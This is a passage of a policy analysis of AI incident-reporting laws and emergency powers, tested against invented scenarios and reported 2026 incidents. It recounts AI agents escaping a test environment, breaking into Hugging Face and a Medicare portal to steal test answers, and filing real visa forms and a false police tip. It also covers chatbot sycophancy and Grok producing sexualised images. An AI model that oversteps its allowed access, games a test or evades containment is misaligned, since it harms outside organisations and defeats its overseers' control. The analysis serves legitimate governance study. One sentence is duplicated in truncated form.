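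Mengesha and colleagues wrote that, as of May 2026, only the EU, California and New York required AI-specific incident reporting. By their account, South Korea has no such requirement, although its AI Basic Act took effect in January. Illinois signed its law later, in July. Their claim is hard to reconcile with China's Article 14, unless "incident" excludes the publication of unlawful content. The claim is correct if it refers only to a general duty to report harm to people.

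### Three invented events

The following cases illustrate the differences. They assume that one company makes both the model and the chatbot and meets every size threshold, that the New York and Illinois laws have taken effect, and that each event happens where the relevant law applies.

- **A suicide.** A 17-year-old talks to the chatbot most nights for six months. It agrees that his family would not understand, and he dies by suicide. His parents send the company the transcript.
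- **An attack.** A man uses the chatbot to choose a time and place for an attack with an ordinary weapon. He kills three people and seriously injures nine. The police inform the company.
- **A faulty update.** For five days the chatbot doubles the recommended dose of a common medicine. Of the 40,000 users who receive the advice, 60 suffer serious harm and two of those die. Hospitals alert the company.

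| Law | Suicide | Attack | Faulty update |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 55 | Probably reportable | Disputed | Reportable |
| EU Article 73 | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable, unless the chatbot counts as high-risk |
| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| California SB 243 | Only any crisis referrals, in a yearly total | Not reportable | Not reportable |
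| US securities and breach laws | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| China's Article 14 | Disputed | Probably reportable | Disputed |

Under Article 55, the faulty update is the clearest case, because the chatbot's advice led to deaths and the company can trace the error. In the suicide, the transcript shows a plausible indirect link, but the company could argue that the boy had been ill for years and would have died anyway. The attack is the hardest case, because the attacker's own decision came between the chatbot and the deaths. A cautious company would report all three, because a report costs little compared with a fine of 3% of turnover, but a company worried about lawsuits might not.

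The American result depends more on the kind of event than on its size. The update seriously harmed 60 people, which is above the threshold of 50. But it wouldn't be reportable even if it had harmed 6,000, because wrong medical advice isn't one of the three ways a model can create a catastrophic risk. The attack isn't reportable either, because it had only 12 victims and involved an ordinary weapon. If the chatbot had given expert-level help with a chemical weapon that injured 60 people, the developer would have to report it, unless the information was available elsewhere. If the same weapon had injured only 12 people but could have killed hundreds, lawyers could dispute whether the catastrophic risk had "materialised".

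The best argument for reporting the suicide is "loss of control", a term the laws do not define and a category that requires only one death or injury. The parents' lawyer could argue that a chatbot is out of control if it breaks its developer's safety rules for six months, but that reading is strained because the developer could have changed the chatbot or switched it off at any time.

t is a strained reading, because the developer could have changed the chatbot or switched it off at any time.

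In China, the attacker's use of the chatbot would probably count as misuse. The other two events depend on whether the authorities treat the chatbot's replies as unlawful content.

### The same test on real allegations

Judging by their descriptions, none of the 11 chatbot cases that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026 would have met the three states' definition. None involves stolen model weights, a weapon of mass destruction, an autonomous crime or a model that escaped control, and none comes near 50 victims.

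Five of the 11 events involve deaths, so they could meet the EU's definition if a chatbot directly or indirectly led to the deaths. But most of these events took place in North America, so a provider might dispute whether it had to report them to the AI Office.

If anything, the test overstates how much the state laws cover, because the database tends to miss slow harms such as dependence, which are even further from meeting the legal triggers for a report. The frontier laws therefore leave out the harms that people most often allege against chatbots. SB 243 covers some of these harms, but companies report them as yearly totals, which cannot alert anyone to a particular death.

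### Why legislators chose narrow triggers

Legislators in all three states were mainly concerned with catastrophes. The findings at the start of SB 53 mention AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and describe the aim as warning officials about the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The Illinois bill's Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, spoke of a responsibility to "confront the catastrophic risks", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

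New York's legislators had never intended to cover individual deaths either. Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version of the RAISE Act set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul then pressed for a law closer to California's. The legislature accepted most of California's wording but secured the 72-hour deadline, Route Fifty reports. A shared definition spares developers from classifying each event three times.

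California's legislature justified keeping incident reports confidential on the grounds that they could contain information that would threaten public safety or hamper the response if it became public. That is a good reason to withhold the details of a stolen model or a biological threat, but a much weaker reason to withhold the fact that a chatbot told people the wrong dose.

The wish to protect small companies explains who has to report, but not which events they report. Legislators could have required companies with more than $500 million in revenue to report deaths without adding to small firms' paperwork. A better argument for limiting which events must be reported, though it does not appear in California's findings, is that a company with a billion users will hear of many deaths in which its chatbot's role is unclear, and an emergency agency could not investigate them all.

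The reporting trigger could have been broader. Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, a separate Illinois bill, proposed a reporting channel for safety incidents that would also cover large chatbot providers. Newsom has said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough", and SB 53's findings allow that further legislation may be needed for smaller developers. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend annual updates to the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not of "critical safety incident".

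## What happened when the rules met real incidents in 2026?

Incidents in 2026 gave the reporting laws their first real test. Most involved AI agents undergoing evaluation, not consumer chatbots. An agent is a model that carries out a task with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser. Agents built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into other organisations' computers or sent false information to public bodies. No one is known to have been injured. No US law clearly required the companies to report any of these events, and lawyers disagree about whether EU law did.

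In some ways these events should have been easier to report than a chatbot's harmful advice, because each consisted of specific actions at specific times that the company running the model could look for in its logs. But models under test often run without the monitoring that covers public products. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the safeguards on its public products would have classified the worst of these incidents as unsafe. Chatbot incidents would therefore not necessarily take as long to report. The 2026 incidents still show how quickly companies pass on bad news once they have it, and what officials do with it.

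### Five cases

On 16 July, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, published *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It described a break-in that an autonomous AI agent had carried out from start to finish. The agent had reached some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face had stopped the attack and reported it to the police, but did not know which model the agent ran on.

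Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said the agents were its own. The company had been testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards switched off. The agents got out of their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. They took about 17,600 actions during the attack, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI was slow to realise that its own models had caused the breach at Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the breach on 16 July, still unaware of its models' role. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials that OpenAI had found while investigating its own network. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

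The second case also involved OpenAI. On 19 June, Australian time, one of its internal agents researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. The portal held aggregate figures, and the government said the agent had not accessed any personal information. OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed old training and test runs after the Hugging Face attack.

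*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two of the other cases, both of which Anthropic disclosed in October. In July, one of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. In the other case, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them.

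Least is known about the fifth case, in which Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. According to Fischer and Presta, Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

### Four dates for each case

For each event, the table gives the dates in 2026 when it happened, when the developer detected it, when the developer notified those affected or the authorities, and when the public found out. The Medicare dates are Australian.

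| Case | Event | Detection | Notice | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 8–13 July | 19 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| Anthropic and the Philadelphia police | July | Late September | Early October | By 9 October |
| Anthropic and the visa forms | May and August | Unknown | Unknown | By 9 October |
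| Google and the three companies | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | After nearly two months |

The next table shows the delays, counted from the first day of each event. The ranges allow for dates that are only known approximately.

| Case | Event to detection | Detection to notice | Notice to publication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 days | 1 day | 1 day | 13 days |
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | 14 days | 97 days |
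| Philadelphia police | 7–13 weeks | Under 3 weeks | About a week at most | 9–14 weeks |
| Visa forms | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Over 4 months from the first form |
| Gemini | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Nearly 2 months |

In all three cases with a known detection date, the longest delay came before the developer noticed anything. A legal time limit for reporting would not have shortened that delay, because the limit would not yet have applied. If a 72-hour rule like New York's had covered the Medicare breach, and OpenAI had discovered the breach on 12 August, the Australian government would have heard by 15 August. That is 26 days earlier than it did, but still 57 days after the event.

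OpenAI's one-day gap between detection and notice in the Hugging Face case looks good only if 19 July is treated as the date of detection. The technical report lists several earlier warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about unusual activity on the research network. Staff traced it to a hacking test, and those on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal system, so they shut it down and tightened the restrictions. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the events that led to the attack began the next day.

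OpenAI admits that some of these warnings could have triggered an earlier response. Its senior incident staff had not understood how significant the agents' messages were. The warnings came early enough to prevent the attack, but they were near misses at best. None would have counted as a serious incident in the EU or a critical safety incident in California, because no outsider had yet been harmed.

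The affected organisations did not reliably notice the incidents either. Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did, but could not identify the developer. Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that it apparently took days for anyone to stop the models once they were online. Australia's security agencies missed the Medicare breach until OpenAI reported it. The Philadelphia police had the false tip from July but did not know its source until Anthropic told them. The police criticised what they described as a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it.

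### An email to a public inbox

The Australian government also caused a delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages the government released to parliament.

At 2:42 am on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at its address for public reports of security problems. OpenAI wrote that one of its models had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password, and offered a briefing. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed on 15 September that the weakness was real. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

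Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, after a call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), he complained that the company had taken "way too long" and that the manner of the notification was unacceptable. Both complaints were fair, but an email in mid-August would have saved weeks, whereas a better address would have saved only days. Australia had no dedicated AI safety law requiring a company to make such a report or specifying where to send it.

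### Why California did not require a report

California's SB 53 was the only US frontier AI law in force during these events, and it covers OpenAI. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from an AI governance think tank, notes that state officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting.

The wording of the law makes that conclusion easy to understand. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as an injury, and nobody was hurt. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, go through its three conditions, all of which an incident must meet:

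1. The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The agents bypassed restrictions and tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers. But they may have been using every available means to solve the task, without trying to hide anything.
2. This happened outside a test designed to provoke it. The test was meant to bring out hacking skills in a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, its designers had not planned for an attack on a real company, so this condition is arguably met.
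3. The incident showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, in the law's narrow sense of the term. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet, because the financial harm was limited and the link to a future catastrophe is remote.

They mainly object that the law gets the order wrong. Officials are entitled to a report only if a model has been deceptive or has become more dangerous, but they would often need a detailed report to judge whether either had happened. The Hugging Face case supports this objection, because OpenAI needed weeks and several outside advisers to establish what its agents had done, and California's ordinary deadline is 15 days.

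The other cases, which involved aggregate health statistics, a false tip, unprocessed forms and, for Gemini, three hacked companies with no reported injuries, are even further below the threshold. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their 72-hour deadline would probably not have applied to any of these events either.

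### The dispute over EU law

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office. The AI Act required it to do so only if the attack was a "serious incident". Fischer and Presta say it arguably was not, since it led to none of the harms on the Act's list. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the attack was reportable but warn that future incidents may not be.

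The disagreement is possible because the definition is loose. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that many of its terms are undefined or vague. Stolen credentials and compromised servers could count as serious harm to property, or as a financial loss that isn't serious enough to qualify. The European Commission's non-binding guidance favours reporting.

A second dispute is over whether the Act's research exemption covers the incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report in which people familiar with the matter said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Legal experts have questioned whether the Act applies, since the incidents happened during testing. If the exemption covers them, a company could avoid reporting on its most capable models when they have the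 fewest safeguards.

The AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic before these disputes were settled, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October. Anthropic's Claude had attacked three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests, in a case separate from Gemini's. The AI Office had judged the two companies' voluntarily submitted documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report. It therefore sent both companies formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Stanciuc adds that the Commission also wanted more detail on the breaches and whether they had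 affected any EU-based organisations.

As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not formally opened an investigation, although some accounts already call this one. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January.

The AI Office has been slow compared with the pace of the incidents. Its requests became public 85 days after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and it was still assessing the answers almost two months later. The delay is partly excusable, because the Office gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August, after the attack, and is testing the limits of the Act for the first time. But if it needs nearly five months to decide whether to open a case on an incident that the company itself reported, it is unlikely to stop a fault spreading through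 a popular chatbot.

### What the companies did voluntarily

Most of what the public knows about these events comes from voluntary disclosures. GovAI lists the sources as independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the companies their agents had breached, and it does not list any mandatory reports.

Some disclosures were quick and detailed. OpenAI published preliminary findings two days after detecting suspicious activity. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its account of the attack, and worked with METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI, on an outside assessment of the models' behaviour. They were to publish their findings separately, along with the terms of their engagement. OpenAI's technical report includes the sequence of missed warnings, which California's short reporting form would not have required. Anthropic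 also published a detailed report on its breaches, and told the US government about the visa forms itself.

Voluntary disclosure lets a company decide how much outsiders see. GovAI found that the investigations produced concrete lessons, but their limited scope left important questions unanswered. A company can also stay silent, as Google did until a reporter called. Arnold and Llerena point out that more open companies then face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones, which gives the next company a reason to say less.

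OpenAI apologised to Australia in writing on 28 September, in *How we will do better for Australia* (OpenAI, 2026), and in person eight days later. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that the company had learnt "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). OpenAI now promises to notify those affected immediately and keep them updated, and it is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches. Kwon also said OpenAI would support tighter rules, such as mandatory reporting of breaches.

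At the same hearing, Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said his company would have told the government "within a matter of days or sooner". That may be true once Anthropic knows about a breach, but for about two months nobody at the company noticed the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which became public the same week as the hearing.

### Should a company finish its inquiry first?

OpenAI told Australia only after completing its internal investigation, and it now regrets waiting. Waiting can be reasonable, because early accounts are often wrong and mistakes can hurt bystanders. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes how Hugging Face revised its account as evidence came in. Hugging Face corrected the length of the attack and the description of the datasets. On 30 July it also corrected what it had said about third parties, because the people who maintain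 the hacking test had played no part in OpenAI's use of it.

The number of possible incidents is another reason. OpenAI's review covered billions of training and test runs, and an agency that received a notice about every odd one would soon stop reading the notices. An early notice can also create legal risk before a company knows what it is admitting. Albanese said Australia's inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. Fischer and Presta see less risk of charges in the US, where the main computer crime law requires proof that someone intended the unauthorised access.

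These are good reasons to be careful about what a company publishes and to screen out trivial cases, but much weaker reasons for keeping a known breach from the organisation that suffered it. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, but Services Australia remained unaware of the weakness in its portal for at least 29 days. A criminal could have found the same weakness during that time.

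When a full report would get in the way of the response, Arnold and Llerena suggest that the company send a simple notice first and the details once it has dealt with the incident. OpenAI did roughly this when it told Hugging Face within a day, and the technical report followed later. Hugging Face also acknowledged in its own first notice that it was still assessing whether the attack had affected customer data, so the later corrections did not make that notice misleading.

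In Australia, waiting did not produce a clear account. Government Services Minister Katy Gallagher said officials were not confident they knew what the agent had been doing until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September, 12 days after the email.

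## Who can act in an emergency, and how quickly?

The Medicare breach was long over by the time Australian officials heard about it, but a chatbot emergency may still be going on when someone notices it. If a single user is about to die or hurt someone, somebody has to reach that user within hours. If a fault is spreading through a popular product, somebody has to change the product before more people rely on it.

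### Crisis lines, parents and police

A company that sees signs of danger in a conversation can show the user a crisis line, alert a parent or contact the police. The EU and US reporting laws do not require it to call the police about an individual user, so companies largely set their own thresholds.

A chatbot can show a crisis line without waiting for a human decision. The model can include the number in its reply, or separate software can add it. In Anthropic's Claude app, a classifier that looks for signs of suicide risk displays a banner with helplines for the user's country. The threshold can be low, because users can ignore a banner they don't need. However, users at risk can ignore it too, and OpenAI says ChatGPT repeatedly referred Adam Raine to help before he died by suicide.

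Alerting a parent brings in someone who can check on a teenager in person. OpenAI introduced such alerts in September 2025 for teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's. Software flags conversations with possible signs of self-harm, and a small team reviews them and notifies the parent if it judges the distress to be acute. The alerts don't cover adults or teenagers with unlinked accounts, and a parent may be contributing to the distress. The tests of ChatGPT's teenage version showed that an alert may also fail to arrive in time.

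Companies have been most reluctant to call the police. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that its reviewers could refer a user to the police over an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. At the time, it did not refer cases of self-harm, to protect users' privacy. This may also be safer, since armed officers can make a suicidal crisis worse. But if an adult user lives alone and ignores the helpline, then without the police, the company has no way to get help to them.

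### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people at a home and a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, and then killed herself. About 25 others were injured. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier without telling the police, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

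OpenAI's vice-president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February (O'Leary, 2026). Software had detected the account in June 2025 and passed it to human reviewers, who considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to alert the police. They banned the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required for a police referral.

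The suspect's conversations described violent scenarios, according to ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. CP24 (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed its staff had considered a referral. "Violent scenarios" could mean a plan or a horror story, so it is hard to judge the reviewers without reading the conversations.

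The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI had contacted them after the shooting, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had got around its ban by using a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. The ban also hadn't alerted anyone who could have visited her.

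According to O'Leary's letter, reviewers can now refer a user even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and specialists in mental health and behaviour help the reviewers with difficult cases. OpenAI promised a direct contact point for Canadian police, referrals to local helplines, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds its software uses. O'Leary wrote that, under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

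OpenAI had begun revising the criteria "several months" before the letter. O'Leary does not mention any review of accounts the company had banned under the old rules. Such a review would make sense whenever a company lowers its threshold, because its staff have already read the banned users' conversations and judged them serious enough for a ban.

Canadian governments have so far relied on pressure and litigation. Federal ministers met OpenAI two weeks after the shooting and asked for the police contact point, but OpenAI's promises to them are voluntary. In September, British Columbia sued the company in California, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*, 2026). The province's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the case, and the company is challenging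 the order (paNOW, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

Newer allegations, if true, would strengthen the case against OpenAI. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) summarises a Mother Jones investigation, which alleges that in the months before the attack ChatGPT engaged in graphic violent fantasies with the attacker, advised her on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories, and explained how to test her gun's magazine. Practical questions about a gun are much better evidence of preparation than a violent story. If any of these conversations took place after June 2025, she must have used a different account from the one OpenAI had banned.

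Nobody can know whether a call to the police in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting. But the RCMP said afterwards that officers had visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns and had once seized guns there, which they later returned. OpenAI's reviewers had only the conversations to go on, but a referral would have reached a police force that already had reasons to take it seriously.

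### Missed threats and false alarms

Companies should not necessarily report every violent conversation. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, of whom 200 are preparing an attack in a given year. With strict criteria, the company reports 180 of them to the police but also wrongly reports one in 100,000 other users, or about 10,000 people. Fewer than 2% of its reports concern real threats. With looser criteria, it reports ten more attackers but wrongly reports one in 10,000 other users, or about 100,000 people. Fewer than one in 500 of its reports then concerns a real threat.

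These numbers are invented. Preventing ten attacks could be worth a great deal of police time, but each false alarm harms the person involved, who may be a novelist or a teenager with a dark sense of humour. False alarms also take up officers' attention, and if there are too many, the police may start to overlook real threats.

Surveillance also does less visible harm. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) note in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that users expect their use of AI to be private and may therefore enter personal data. If users learn that a stranger may read their messages and call the police, some will stop confiding in the chatbot, including people it could have persuaded to get help. The risks are greater in countries where the police pursue dissidents or gay people, so a single worldwide threshold would be a mistake.

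The case for a lower threshold for police referrals is strongest for users whom human reviewers have already banned for violence. Far fewer users are banned this way than are flagged by software, so referring more of them would produce far fewer false alarms than loosening the criteria for everyone. After a ban, the company also sees no further warning signs unless it finds the user's next account. A specialist from outside the company could review these bans within a day and ask the police whether they already know the person. The police would not have to visit every banned user.

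### Pulling back a faulty product

When a fault affects many users, the developer can change the product for all of them at once. A rollback restores an earlier version of the model. A restriction keeps the model running but blocks a topic, a feature or a group of users. A suspension switches the product off while the developer looks for a solution, and a withdrawal takes it off the market. Often the fastest measure is to rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation.

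If a developer rolls back a model in its own app, that may not help people who use the model through other companies. If the bank whose chatbot gave the wrong deadline pays for access to one specific version of a model, it keeps that version until it chooses another. The bank can correct the instructions it gives the chatbot or switch the chatbot off, but it cannot repair the model.

Taking a product away can also hurt the people who depend on it. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a friend, and the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. The risk of such harm is a reason to plan a withdrawal carefully if the danger is moderate, but it hardly justifies leaving a dangerous product running.

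Two well-known cases show how much response times can differ. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o so sycophantic that it praised absurd business ideas and encouraged users who said they had stopped taking their medication. In the winter of 2025–26, users of the social network X asked its built-in chatbot, xAI's Grok, to undress women and children in photographs, and Grok posted many of the images publicly.

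| | GPT-4o's sycophancy | Grok's sexualised images |
|---|---|---|
| Fault reaches users | 24–25 April 2025 | Late December 2025, with a surge from about the 29th |
| Who notices | Users, within two days | Women in the photographs, other users and journalists, within days |
| Company's first public response | 27 April: chief executive Sam Altman promises fixes | 3–4 January 2026: Musk and X warn users against making illegal images |
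| First fix | 27 April: new system prompt | 9 January: X limits Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers |
| Fuller fix | 28–29 April: rollback | 14 January: X announces a block on editing real people into revealing clothing |
| Outside authorities | No order before the rollback | Indonesia blocks Grok on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January; regulators in Britain, California and the EU open investigations on 12, 14 and 26 January |
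| Start to first fix | 3 days | About 11 days |
| Start to fuller fix | 5 days | About 16 days |

Some expert testers found the model's behaviour "slightly off" before OpenAI released the update, according to an account the company published on 2 May 2025. OpenAI went ahead because its standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. It had no specific test for sycophancy. The company later promised to treat such problems as grounds for stopping a launch.

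The rollback was quick, but it could only restore the previous version of GPT-4o, which did poorly in Transluce's later tests. Those results suggest that sycophancy was not limited to the withdrawn update. A company that rolls back a model should therefore retest the older version rather than assume it is safe.

The Grok case took longer even though the remedy was technically simpler. X could have switched off image editing on the first day and kept the rest of the chatbot running. Instead, it first limited the feature to paying subscribers and left other routes open, including the separate Grok app. Reporters could still produce such images after the block of 14 January.

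The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. At that rate, roughly 270,000 images a day, a restriction a week earlier could have prevented about 1.9 million of them.

In both cases, outsiders drew attention to the fault quickly because it was easy to see. Users posted screenshots of GPT-4o's flattery, and Grok published its images itself. People would take much longer to notice the bank's wrong deadline. Five days is therefore close to the best people can expect for faults that only users can spot, unless companies get better at finding them before release.

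### What authorities in Europe can order

The EU's AI Act contains the broadest emergency powers. Under Article 93, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can tell the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a provider that does not comply. But the Commission normally has to gather documents first and may also have to evaluate the model before acting, and the article sets no deadline for any of this. The AI Office's slow start with OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that the process could take months.

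National regulators can act against individual AI systems, including chatbots that the Act does not class as high-risk. If they find that a system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 79 lets them order its operator to correct, withdraw or recall it. The regulator can give the operator at most 15 working days, or three weeks, to comply. The fault in the bank example lasted less time than that. If one company makes both the model and the chatbot, as with ChatGPT, the AI Office generally acts instead of the national regulator.

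Regulators can act faster under other laws. On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT exposed the titles of some users' conversations and some subscribers' payment details. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data 11 days later, and the company took ChatGPT offline in the country until 28 April. The authority could act quickly because data protection law lets it impose a temporary ban before it finishes investigating. Indonesia and Malaysia used the power to block a service, which is even blunter because it also cuts off users who have done nothing wrong.

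### Washington demands immediate disclosure

No US agency has a general power to order a harmful chatbot off the market. State attorneys general and consumer agencies can ask a court for an order, but they first have to build a case. In 2026, the federal government responded mainly by demanding that companies report incidents to it sooner, but AI agents, not consumer chatbots, prompted that demand.

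In October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted real visa applications, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said companies had to disclose such incidents immediately and repair any harm. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. The task force called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step but named no penalty or means of enforcement, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. Without a law behind it, the demand depends on companies' wish to stay on good terms with the government. That may be enough to make a company that sells to federal agencies comply, but it may have less effect on a small developer of companion apps.

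The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first formal meeting, on 15 October, still did not discuss any new laws or rules. Emil Michael, a senior defence official, was assigned to build a system that developers would use to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safety rules). The task force also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Its 120 days run out in mid-February 2027.

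Four weeks after that meeting, Michael was still describing "progress" on national reporting standards, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). The task force was also considering how to let operators of banks, power grids and other critical infrastructure report attacks without fear of legal consequences.

On 3 December, the task force and AI company leaders agreed on deadlines for four goals of a separate accord, including hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls the accord nonbinding, while President Trump has called it "morally binding", Stan reports. Officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX that day (The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*), but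 not the companion-chatbot company Character.AI.

### The October 2026 practices

The most detailed federal document so far is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA. The three agencies set technical standards, secure national intelligence systems and protect civilian infrastructure. The document lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and these may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

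In a **control incident**, one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator used to limit the task or keep humans in charge. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. The definition does not require harm to anyone outside the company.

A **control near miss** did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

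Because the definition does not require outside harm, it would have covered problems that the state laws did not. For example, the unauthorised internet access that OpenAI's staff saw in late May was probably already a control incident.

Several of the practices address the failures that followed. The agencies advise companies to agree on severity scores in advance, rehearse their response, and build a way to block or stop an agent quickly. They also recommend verifying and strengthening containment before letting an agent resume, since tighter restrictions can fail, as OpenAI's did in July.

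The definitions exclude most chatbot harm. GPT-4o flattered its users but took no unauthorised action, and Grok made its images because users asked for them. The conversations before the Tumbler Ridge shooting would not count either. The definitions would cover a bank's chatbot if it began approving refunds that the bank had told it to leave to staff, but not if it quoted the wrong deadline. Severity scores, rehearsals and a channel for outsiders to report problems would be just as useful for chatbots, and a company could adopt them without waiting for new guidance.

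Hoefer notes that the agencies provide channels for companies to share information with them about incidents and near misses. Companies may be more candid if they believe the recipients are technical experts who are independent of politics. That became harder to believe in November, when PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the NIST centre behind the practices had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

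The table shows which of these measures are binding.

| Measure | Addressed to | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office orders under Article 93 | Providers of general-purpose models | Yes, backed by fines |
| National regulators' orders under Article 79 | Operators of AI systems that present a risk | Yes |
| US task force's demand for disclosure | AI companies | The task force says so, but it has named no penalty |
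| White House accord | Companies that signed it | No |
| October 2026 practices | Organisations that train, evaluate or deploy capable agents | No |
| OpenAI's promises to Canada | OpenAI | No |

### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

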